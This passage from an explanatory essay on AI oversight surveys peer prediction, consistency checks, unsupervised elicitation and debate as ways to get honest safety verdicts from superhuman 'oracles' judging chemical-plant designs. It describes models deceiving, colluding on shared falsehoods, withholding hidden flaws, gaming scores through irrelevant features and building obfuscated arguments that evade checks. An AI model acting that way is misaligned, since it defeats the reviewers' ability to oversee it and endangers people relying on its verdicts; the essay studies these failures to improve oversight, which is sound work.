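Every participant takes a turn as source with every other as target. There can be several experts, and they can also earn rewards for accurate predictions under the logarithmic rule. In the experiments, the answers were explanations of several hundred words. The expert first read three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, so that it could learn how the two sets of answers were related.

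This example uses the two oracles from before, each right 90% of the time, and an expert that cannot judge chemistry but knows how often each verdict occurs. The table gives the source's score when both oracles are honest.

| Source's verdict | Target's verdict | How often | Expert's probability for the target's verdict | Source's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 9% | 18% → 50% | +1.02 |
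| Dangerous | Safe | 9% | 82% → 50% | −0.49 |
| Safe | Dangerous | 9% | 18% → 11% | −0.49 |
| Safe | Safe | 73% | 82% → 89% | +0.08 |

An honest source earns an average of about 0.063 nats per design. If it always says "safe" while the target stays honest, it earns +0.08 on 82% of designs and −0.49 on the other 18%, for an average of about −0.022. If both always say "safe", an expert that has noticed this can predict the target's verdict without the source's help, so neither earns anything. The score therefore removes the reward for calling everything safe, which was the flaw that ruined rewarding agreement alone.

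### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues extends an earlier result for three agents to any number of agents. It assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are likely to be related. Each participant can report its personal answer or some transformation of it. According to the theorem, it is then an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward.

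The proof relies on a basic fact of information theory, that a source can't make its answer carry more information about the target's by altering it, whether by exchanging answers for one another or merging several into one. Honesty therefore earns the most, though another strategy can earn just as much. If both oracles swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous", and the expert had learned this, they would still earn 0.063 nats. People could easily discover the swap by asking about a few plants they understand.

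Real models have learned from different data and do not share a prior. Theorem 2 allows for this if the pool is large and varied. It assumes that the priors of participants and experts are independent draws from one distribution, and it sets limits on how much the priors can differ and how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another. The limits are *L*₀ for the first and *I*₀ for the second. If there are |*A*| possible answers, and the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

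(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀) / *ε*) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*),

then with probability 1 − *δ* no participant can expect to gain more than *ε* by lying while the others are honest. In the plant example *I*₀ is 1.02. To keep the gain from lying below 0.01 nats with 95% probability, the formula requires about 8,000 oracles and 8,000 experts, even if their priors hardly differ. A smaller pool might work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

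Neither theorem helps much if only one oracle knows about a flaw. Suppose one oracle recognises a hidden flaw and all the others believe the plant is safe. By the scores in the table, it would lose 0.49 each time it gave a warning and gain 0.08 each time it said "safe". In their talk, Qiu and colleagues acknowledged that a participant has no incentive to report something that nobody else knows. They suggested making the pool so large and varied that no participant could be sure of being the only one who knows something, but called this a heuristic rather than a robust solution. To get reports of the 30 hidden flaws, people would need at least two oracles that can recognise them, and probably more.

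### Results with language models

Qiu and colleagues tested the score on 37,079 questions from existing tests in 85 subjects, without showing the answer key to any of the models. In the training experiment, they first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The only expert had 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings of each answer from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

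They also measured how well the scores distinguished honest participants from copies of the same model told to give false but convincing answers. A rating judge did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Adding participants or experts also helped. The trend was similar with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human feedback, which gave misleading answers without being told to.

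Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising result by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the truth alone gains little from an informant, but one who can't has to rely on the informant. An honest informant then helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, which makes the two easier to tell apart. This is encouraging for cases where an oracle outclasses its users, since people would need only a weak expert.

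Some of the paper's other results are less encouraging. The table shows how well each kind of score correlated with the correctness of individual answers, where +1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Rating judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

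Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. That explains the small correlations but not the negative ones, which mean that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones when the expert was larger. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less on scientific subjects. Plant safety draws on physics and chemistry, but also on general knowledge about how operators behave and how equipment wears out.

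The choice of expert can reverse the result. In one comparison, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model answered the same questions, one honestly and one deceptively. A 0.5-billion-parameter expert from the same family scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. For the plants, people could do this only with flaws they can already see.

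### Agreeing about something other than safety

Peer prediction rewards any information that two oracles share, whether or not it concerns safety. Suppose 18% of plant designs have a tall chimney, which has nothing to do with the danger, and both oracles answer "dangerous" when they see one and "safe" otherwise. The expert has learned that their verdicts always match and that 18% of them are "dangerous", so it can predict the target's verdict with certainty from the source's. The source therefore earns −ln 0.18, or 1.71 nats, on 18% of designs and −ln 0.82, or 0.20 nats, on the rest. The average is about 0.47 nats per design, more than seven times what the oracles earned by being honest.

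This is also an equilibrium. If one oracle returned to honest verdicts while the other kept basing its verdicts on chimneys, the honest one would earn nothing at best, because a plant's safety gives no information about its chimney. As long as both based their verdicts on chimneys, the plants they flagged as dangerous would be no more dangerous than the others.

It does not contradict Theorem 1, which only lets a participant transform its own answer to the question. Under the theorem, an oracle whose own answer is "safe" can report "safe", or follow a rule that turns "safe" into "dangerous". It cannot base its report on the chimney, because that would add information its answer doesn't contain. The proof that transforming an answer never adds information is correct, but a real oracle sees the whole design and can base its report on anything in it.

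Gao and colleagues proved in 2016 that this problem is general. They considered students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and grammar, and students who all glance will agree with one another. The proof covers methods that calculate rewards only from participants' reports and don't need to know in advance how the useful information is distributed. However such a method rewards different patterns of shared information, grammar can follow a pattern that earns more than the one quality follows. The method can't detect this because it only receives reports. If careful reading also takes effort, everybody can be better off glancing even when grammar and quality follow the same pattern. For an AI in training, an easily seen feature has a similar advantage, since it is likely to be simpler to learn than chemistry.

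The expert offers some protection here because, in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, it received the question as well as the answers. If the expert could detect the chimney and had learned the oracles' tendency, it would predict the target's verdict before reading the source's, and the source would get no reward. The 0.47 nats therefore applies only to features that both oracles detect and the expert does not. A more capable expert would detect more of them, but weak experts generally gave better results in the tests, and a weak expert misses much that two strong oracles can detect.

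The reviewers would worry more if both oracles reported the reviewers' own opinion instead of chimneys. The oracles might say "dangerous" only about the 70 designs in which reviewers would see a flaw. If the expert cannot anticipate the reviewers, each oracle would earn about 0.25 nats per design this way, four times as much as for honest verdicts that are right 90% of the time. More accurate oracles would have less reason to do this. If they never made a mistake, each would earn about 0.33 nats per design for honest verdicts, more than for repeating the reviewers' opinion but still less than for reporting chimneys.

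Gao and colleagues recommend checking some reports against those of trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants. They compared two ways of using these spot checks. The first adds them to peer prediction. The second rewards a participant for agreeing with the trusted evaluator when there is a check, and otherwise pays a fixed amount. They proved, under fairly mild conditions, that the second needs no more checks than the first for every peer-prediction method of this kind they knew of. Peer prediction can require more checks because it gives each participant a reason to follow the group, which the checks have to outweigh, while a fixed payment gives no such reason.

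Spot checks would soon expose two oracles that reported whether a design had a chimney instead of whether it was safe. But the proof assumes that trusted evaluators are right on average, even if they sometimes make mistakes. Auditors who always overlook the same 20 flaws don't meet this assumption, and two oracles that reported the auditors' opinions would pass every check.

### Collusion

Oracles could also deliberately agree on a false answer. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover only a participant who lies alone, and they ran some initial tests of group deception. They used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and told one, two or three to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies. When half or more of the participants were deceivers, the deceivers scored better than the honest ones, so training on those scores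 would have taught the models to lie.

A smaller expert, with 0.36 billion parameters, did better. It still favoured honesty when two of the four participants were deceivers, and gave mixed results when three were. The researchers also checked whether each participant would have earned more by switching between honesty and deception while the others did not switch. With this expert, honesty was generally the better choice in every mix of honest and deceptive participants.

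The deceivers in these tests were each told to give false answers but had not agreed on anything, so they presumably did not always choose the same falsehood. Colluding oracles could choose a common answer in advance, or follow a shared rule like the one about chimneys. They might not even need to communicate, because two copies of one oracle reason in the same way and can each work out what the other will do. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues proposed adding people and different models to the pool to make collusion harder, and listed protection against collusion as an open problem. They also have not yet trained the experts together with the participants, although an expert could collude too.

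### How independent the oracles would be

The method can also fail with honest oracles if they make the same mistakes. Two copies of the 90%-accurate oracle would always give the same verdict, and once the expert had learned this, each would score 0.47 nats, the same as the oracles that report chimneys. Their scores would rise without any gain in accuracy, because each oracle's mistakes would help predict the other's.

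Current language models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

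Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when the company and architecture differed. People judging difficult designs will want the most accurate oracles, and those may be the least independent. They also can't always tell from public information which models are related. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

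Almost all models share some mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on each of six others. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong answers, only about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one.

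*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the majority vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

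Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Test writers often include a tempting wrong answer, and models that err independently may still choose it. But plant designs can contain tempting wrong answers too, and oracles could agree unanimously because they all learned from the same faulty table of reaction rates. These studies measured mistakes rather than lies, so they do not show that models would find the same dishonest strategy. Still, models that fall for the same wrong answer may well be similar enough to learn the same shortcut.

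### From training to new designs

Even if honesty earned the most in training, people would still have to know whether training had produced an honest oracle. The theorems describe equilibria, in which every participant responds as well as possible to the others, but training may not end at one. Qiu and colleagues trained their model on a fixed set of scored answers rather than letting a pool of oracles adapt until none could gain by changing strategy. Their results are evidence that training on these scores makes a model more accurate, but not that a pool of strategic oracles would settle on honesty.

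Oracles could also score highly in training by all saying what a well-read chemist would say. Like the human simulator, they would differ from honest oracles only on plants whose danger depends on chemistry that people don't understand. Qiu and colleagues tested their model on questions it had not trained on, but these came from the same collections as the training questions, and people knew all the answers.

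Peer prediction has an advantage over audits and outcomes because it needs no answer key. People can score the oracles on every new design, including those with chemistry that no reviewer understands, so an oracle cannot rely on difficult questions going unscored. But Qiu and colleagues note that the scores are relative, showing only which participant did better than another. If all the oracles withheld the same 30 flaws, none would lose points for it, and one of them would still rank first.

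## Using the oracle's consistency with itself

Peer prediction needs several oracles, but people can also check one oracle by comparing its answers with each other. Suppose it says that, within forty years, a plant has a 2% chance of a toxic leak and a 0.5% chance of a fire or a toxic leak. Every toxic leak counts as "a fire or a toxic leak", so the second chance can't be lower than the first. Reviewers can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong without knowing any chemistry, but they can't tell which.

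Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general way of testing systems that outperform people. Testers need a rule that if some questions *x* have a relation *P* to each other, their true answers *y* must have a relation *Q*:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

They ask the system the questions and check whether its answers satisfy *Q*. If the answers don't, at least one of them is false, because the true answers would satisfy *Q*.

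### Checks that suit designs

| Check | Questions about a plant | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will it have a serious failure within forty years? Will it run for forty years without one? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words, or about the same drawings with the tanks renumbered | The probabilities are equal |
| Parts and whole | Will there be a fire? A leak? A fire or a leak? | The third is at least as high as each of the others, and no higher than their sum |
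| Conditions | Will the cooling fail? If it does, will the reactor explode? Will both happen? | The first two multiplied together give the third |
| Added risk | Will it fail within ten years? Within forty? | The second is at least as high as the first |

People should put each question to a fresh copy of the oracle that can't see the other answers. Otherwise, the oracle could adjust its numbers to make them consistent.

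The last kind of check also works with changes to the design, but reviewers have to be sure that the change can only add risk. Removing a relief valve may seem to do so, but it also removes a place where the plant could leak. If the reviewers are wrong about the effect of a change, an honest and accurate oracle will fail the check. They can be more confident that storing a tonne of explosives next to the reactor would only add risk. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, so that every violation was a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors.

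### What the checks have found

One of the systems they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and no castling, turning the board around doesn't change who should win. Yet turning the board changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions of this kind. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but once Black had made that move, it put the chance at 0%. A beginner can therefore recognise some of the errors made by a system that surpasses every expert.

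Such errors were rare, though, and became rarer when the program searched more positions before answering, so reviewers who ask a strong oracle only a few dozen questions may find none. Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm that evolved positions to maximize the contradictions, and it found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. The table shows how often two OpenAI models violated a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows GPT-4's results when the researchers told it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

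| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tried |
| Bayes' rule, a check on conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 improved on the check that the instruction targeted but not on the others. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and asked again after making their criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases it refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. An oracle with the same inconsistency might call a plant dangerous but approve the same plant with explosives added next to the reactor.

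Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks with a common measure. They imagine that the forecaster has to accept bets at its stated probabilities, and they measure a contradiction by the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee whatever happens. If the forecaster gives an event probability *a* and its opposite probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

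−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

This is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the paper's threshold for failing a check. The measure suits rare disasters because it is stricter near 0 and 1. If an oracle gives a plant a 0.1% chance of failing and a 98% chance of not failing, the total is 1.9 percentage points short of 100%, and the oracle narrowly fails the check. With 50% and 51.9%, the total would be off by the same amount, but the guaranteed profit would be less than a thirtieth as large.

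OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Forecasters in the study that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the combined checks and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Correlations for single checks varied more. The correlation was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities on one set of questions, and −0.36 for the negation check on another, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

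They then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by removing its contradictions. They asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and moved its answers to the nearest consistent set. The answers became more consistent on the checks they used, but neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved. This is less surprising because some of the checks are easy to pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes both the negation and paraphrase checks.

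Newer models do better on simple checks but still fail some. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of its models on two checks, including the rule that an event can't be less likely than another event that implies it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which violated the negation rule by 0.064. An open model violated it by 0.122 or 0.293, depending on how the researchers read off its probabilities. But when a question had three possible answers, the sum of Jev's probabilities exceeded 1 by 0.14. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) finds that forecasting systems still commonly break elementary rules when people ask them related questions separately. Examining the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, as well as the numbers, improved both consistency and accuracy.

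Training a model to be accurate can also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for correct forecasts in a 2025 experiment also reduced its contradictions, although the training didn't target them. People have no outcomes to train on for the 30 hidden flaws, so they would have to train for consistency and rely on that to improve accuracy.

### Training a classifier to be consistent

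Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made an early attempt at this, called contrast-consistent search. They took yes-or-no questions and completed each one twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No". They ran both versions through a language model and trained a small classifier to turn the model's internal activity into a probability that the version is true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", the classifier's loss on the question is

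(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is the negation check. It is zero for a classifier that always answers 50%, so the second term penalises indecision, giving that classifier a loss of 0.25 on every question. The formula doesn't use any correct answers.

The classifier was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a classifier trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in front of the question to mislead one of the models, that model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. They did not test a model that was lying.

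The second term would cause trouble for safety verdicts because it penalizes uncertainty. Suppose the oracle believes that a plant has a 40% risk of failure. A classifier that reports 40% for failure and 60% for no failure passes the negation check but still has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, while one that reports 0% and 100% has a loss of zero.

A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't refer to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a classifier for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the best possible loss. The proof sets *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question has the property, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 when it doesn't, which makes both terms zero for every question. For example, a classifier that reports whether a plant has a tall chimney gets a perfect score.

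Training could still find the truth if truth were the most prominent pattern in the model's activity. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the classifier's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each text mentioned whether Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, thought the review was positive or negative. The classifiers learned Alice's opinion. In the plant case, a classifier that had learned the reviewers' opinion in the same way would miss exactly the 30 hidden flaws. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same difficulty separating what a model knows from what it knows somebody else believes.

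### Letting a model label its own questions

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement to consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels *D* is

*U*(*D*) = *α* × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given the others) − (number of contradictions),

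where *α* sets how much predictability counts. With thousands of questions nobody can try every set of labels, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to about eight questions.
2. Pick another question and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the questions labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
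4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the model on the finished labels.

The results were so good that Wen and colleagues at first suspected they had accidentally trained on the correct answers. On a test of common misconceptions, the model reached 90.9% accuracy when trained on its own labels and 92.0% when trained on correct ones. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched one trained with human labels, but it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming.

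Language models are far better than people at one of the tasks, which was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Training on the model's own labels gave about 80% accuracy, as good as training on correct labels. Five human annotators gave perfectly consistent answers but were right only 60% of the time.

The method can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, as expected, since nothing in the question pointed to the sun. Relatedly, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of training succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the data well. An oracle that learned chemistry from human writing may meet this condition for familiar reactions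 but not for the ones behind the hidden flaws.

Consistency turned out to matter less than predictability. It mainly served to stop the search from giving every question the same label, which would be perfectly predictable but uninformative. This works when the questions are comparisons, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. But calling all 1,000 plants safe involves no contradiction, so the consistency rules would not exclude that answer. People could instead ask which of two plants is more dangerous. But in about 94% of random pairs, neither plant has a hidden flaw, so the model could label nearly all of the pairs without any concept of a hidden flaw.

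### Testing the methods under harder conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the test questions in these studies were convenient in several ways: truth was usually the most prominent pattern, about half of the answers were true, and every question had an answer the model could give. They built sets of questions without these conveniences and tested a range of methods on them, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods included contrast-consistent search; a method similar to internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly labels examples for itself; and easy-to-hard training, in which a classifier learned from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

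To test the effect of a more prominent pattern, the researchers asked which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was right and added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than five, and a change of tense by less than two. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. An engineer's approval on a drawing could affect an oracle's verdict as the remark about the professor did.

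For the second test, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some harmless and some that downloaded and ran malicious software. The training sets contained 50%, 99% or 100% harmless sequences. The researchers measured how often a method rated a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. With the 99% and 100% sets, no method got above 0.75 except easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use those sets. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Contrast-consistent search had reached 0.75 with the smaller model after training on the 50% set.

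Part of the reason is how contrast-consistent search prepares its data. It subtracts the average of each group to remove the trivial difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No". If every claim in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false. The method did get significantly worse on mathematics when every training solution was correct. But it did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong, which this explanation does not predict.

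Safety verdicts will normally be unbalanced, because designers try to make safe designs. In the plant example, 900 of the 930 designs that the reviewers would pass are sound, or about 97%. People can't balance the set by hand because they don't know which designs are flawed. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a rough classifier to pick a more balanced set, but warn that the other problems they describe could affect it. With the plants, the classifier would probably pick designs that look dangerous to people, making the reviewers' opinion an even more prominent pattern.

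Even the best score, 0.87, would mean that 13% of the 900 sound plants, or 117, rank as more dangerous than a typical plant with a hidden flaw. At 0.75 the number would be 225.

For the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that nobody can mark right or wrong, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would assign high confidence to the mathematics and low confidence to the opinions. Several methods ranked the correct and incorrect solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but all of them assigned nearly as much confidence to the opinions. An oracle that did not know how a new catalyst behaves might judge it as confidently as it judges a steam boiler.

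The researchers tried two remedies. They combined contrast-consistent search with easy-to-hard training, hoping the easy questions would exclude irrelevant patterns. They also pooled the votes of 128 or 256 classifiers, in case some of them had found the truth. Neither remedy worked reliably, although some pooled classifiers were the only ones to follow factual correctness more than politics. The study did not cover every method or any systems that deliberately interfere with the test, and some of its material is artificial, such as the mixture of arithmetic and politics. The researchers worry most that such a method could fail without anyone noticing, since people would use it where they have no correct answers to check it against.

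### One coherent story

The checks so far test whether the oracle's answers can all be true together. An oracle can pass them by describing a world that could exist but doesn't. Suppose it knows that a plant has a 40% risk of exploding because of a by-product that no reviewer knows about. It could answer every question as an honest oracle would if the by-product didn't exist. It might then give the plant a 1% chance of a fire, a 2% chance of a leak, a 2.5% chance of either and a 97.5% chance of neither. These numbers satisfy every rule in the table of checks, because the laws of probability hold in the imaginary world too. Asking more questions would not help if the oracle kept describing the same imaginary world.

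Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency tests could help detect lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is plausible when a lie touches facts that people know. If the oracle denies that a certain by-product can form, reviewers can ask about an older plant where it did form, and the oracle has to contradict either itself or the record. But this only works if the reviewers know about the older plant. A human simulator also doesn't have to keep track of a lie, because it answers from the reviewers' own picture of the world, which already fits everything they know.

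A simulator that copied real reviewers exactly would sometimes fail consistency checks, because people contradict themselves. Training it to be consistent would turn it into a simulator of a more careful reviewer who still doesn't know about the by-product.

If the rule is sound and the questions are clear, a failed check proves that at least one answer is false or, if the answers are probabilities, that they can't all be right. It doesn't prove that the oracle lied, because an honest oracle can have contradictory beliefs and some contradictions are noise. However, Fluri and colleagues found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the large differences between answers to paraphrased questions. Passing the checks proves only that the oracle didn't contradict itself on those questions.

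What people do after a failed check also matters. Suppose the oracle puts the risk of an explosion at 2%, but at 40% when an engineer words the question differently. The method that Paleka and colleagues used to reconcile forecasts would replace both numbers with about 10%. The answers would then be consistent, but the 40% may have been the only time the oracle reported the hidden flaw. The reviewers would do better to hold back the design and investigate why the oracle gave the higher number. If developers instead train the oracle until the two answers agree, and also reward it for agreeing with the reviewers, it will probably answer 2% both times.

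## Having a second system attack the verdict

An oracle that describes a safe but imaginary plant can pass every consistency check. A second system that knows as much chemistry could show the reviewers where the description differs from the real plant. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems against each other for this purpose. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true, useful information. One system wins exactly when the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

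Neither system has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong, so if both judge a plant to be dangerous, both can give that answer. Developers need the debates only for training, and afterwards people can use a system's first answer without a debate.

### A debate about one plant

Suppose one of the 30 plants with hidden flaws has a reactor in which air would form a by-product that makes the reaction run away. One system, the defender, says the plant is safe because its cooling can remove all the heat from the reaction. The other, the attacker, replies that the by-product would triple that heat. The defender accepts this but says no air can get into the reactor. The attacker then points to a valve on the drawings that opens to the outside air whenever the power fails. The dispute now depends on what this valve does, which a reviewer can look up.

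Reviewers don't need to understand the by-product, because the two systems agree about it. Debate could therefore expose flaws that reviewers would never find alone. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about mistaken feedback doesn't cover this case, because the attacker tries to correct the reviewers' opinion before the reviewers assign the reward.

Debate can also greatly reduce the amount of checking. Suppose the case for the plant's safety consists of 1,000 claims that must all be true. The defender divides them into two groups of 500 and says that both groups hold. The attacker picks the group it thinks contains a false claim, the defender divides that group in two, and so on. Because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten halvings leave a single claim. At each halving, the reviewers check that the two parts together would establish the whole, and at the end they judge the last claim. They make about ten small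 judgements instead of 1,000, and a million claims would take about 20.

If one of the claims is false, an attacker that knows which one can always choose the half that contains it. If every claim is true, the attacker ends up disputing a true one and loses. One path through the argument is therefore evidence about all of it. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, where a beginner can't judge the moves but can see which of two strong players won.

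Debate suits safety questions in another way. Nobody can show that a design is safe by trying sequences of events one at a time, but the attacker has to name only one that leads to disaster. In symbols, a defender can win the debate about plant *q* if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that it can give an argument *x* such that, whatever objection *y* the attacker raises, the judge *H* still decides for "safe". Each further exchange adds another ∃ and ∀. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that merely checks one system's answer in polynomial time can settle only the problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

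The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm rather than a human. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say only experiments can show where this is true. They worry that people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion. If the dispute about the plant narrowed to whether the by-product is harmful, and the reviewers were sure that it isn't, the honest attacker would lose. After enough such losses, it would learn not to mention the by-product.

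### A false step that nobody can find

An attacker that knows a verdict is wrong may still not know which claim is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they organised between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose the defender gives a 1,000-step argument that a dangerous plant is safe, and exactly one step is false. The attacker has learned from thousands of similar reactors that this kind of plant explodes, but it can't tell which step is wrong. The debate repeatedly halves the argument, and each time the attacker has to guess which half contains the false step. It guesses right ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in a thousand debates. It loses the others, so training on these results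 would reward the defender for lying.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its own error is. Let *F* be the false claim that the plant is safe, and let *A* be a claim that, as far as either side knows, has an even chance of being true. The defender asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false and the second counts as true by the rules of logic. The defender can then support each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain claim, making four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false.

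People can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the error. For example, a quick test proves that the number RSA-2048 has smaller factors, but nobody has found them. If a debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it, everyone knows that at least one of these statements is false. Anyone who could reliably tell which, for smaller and smaller ranges, could factor the number.

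The reviewers can't reject every long argument, because the honest case for a sound plant may also need 1,000 true steps. In the physics debates, some honest arguments had about 30 parts when less than half of the argument had been worked out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single part to decide for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of the judge.

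Random checks don't help much either. To have a 95% chance of finding one false step in 1,000, reviewers would have to check 950 steps. If the argument could fail only when at least 50 steps were false, about 60 checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws don't overturn it.

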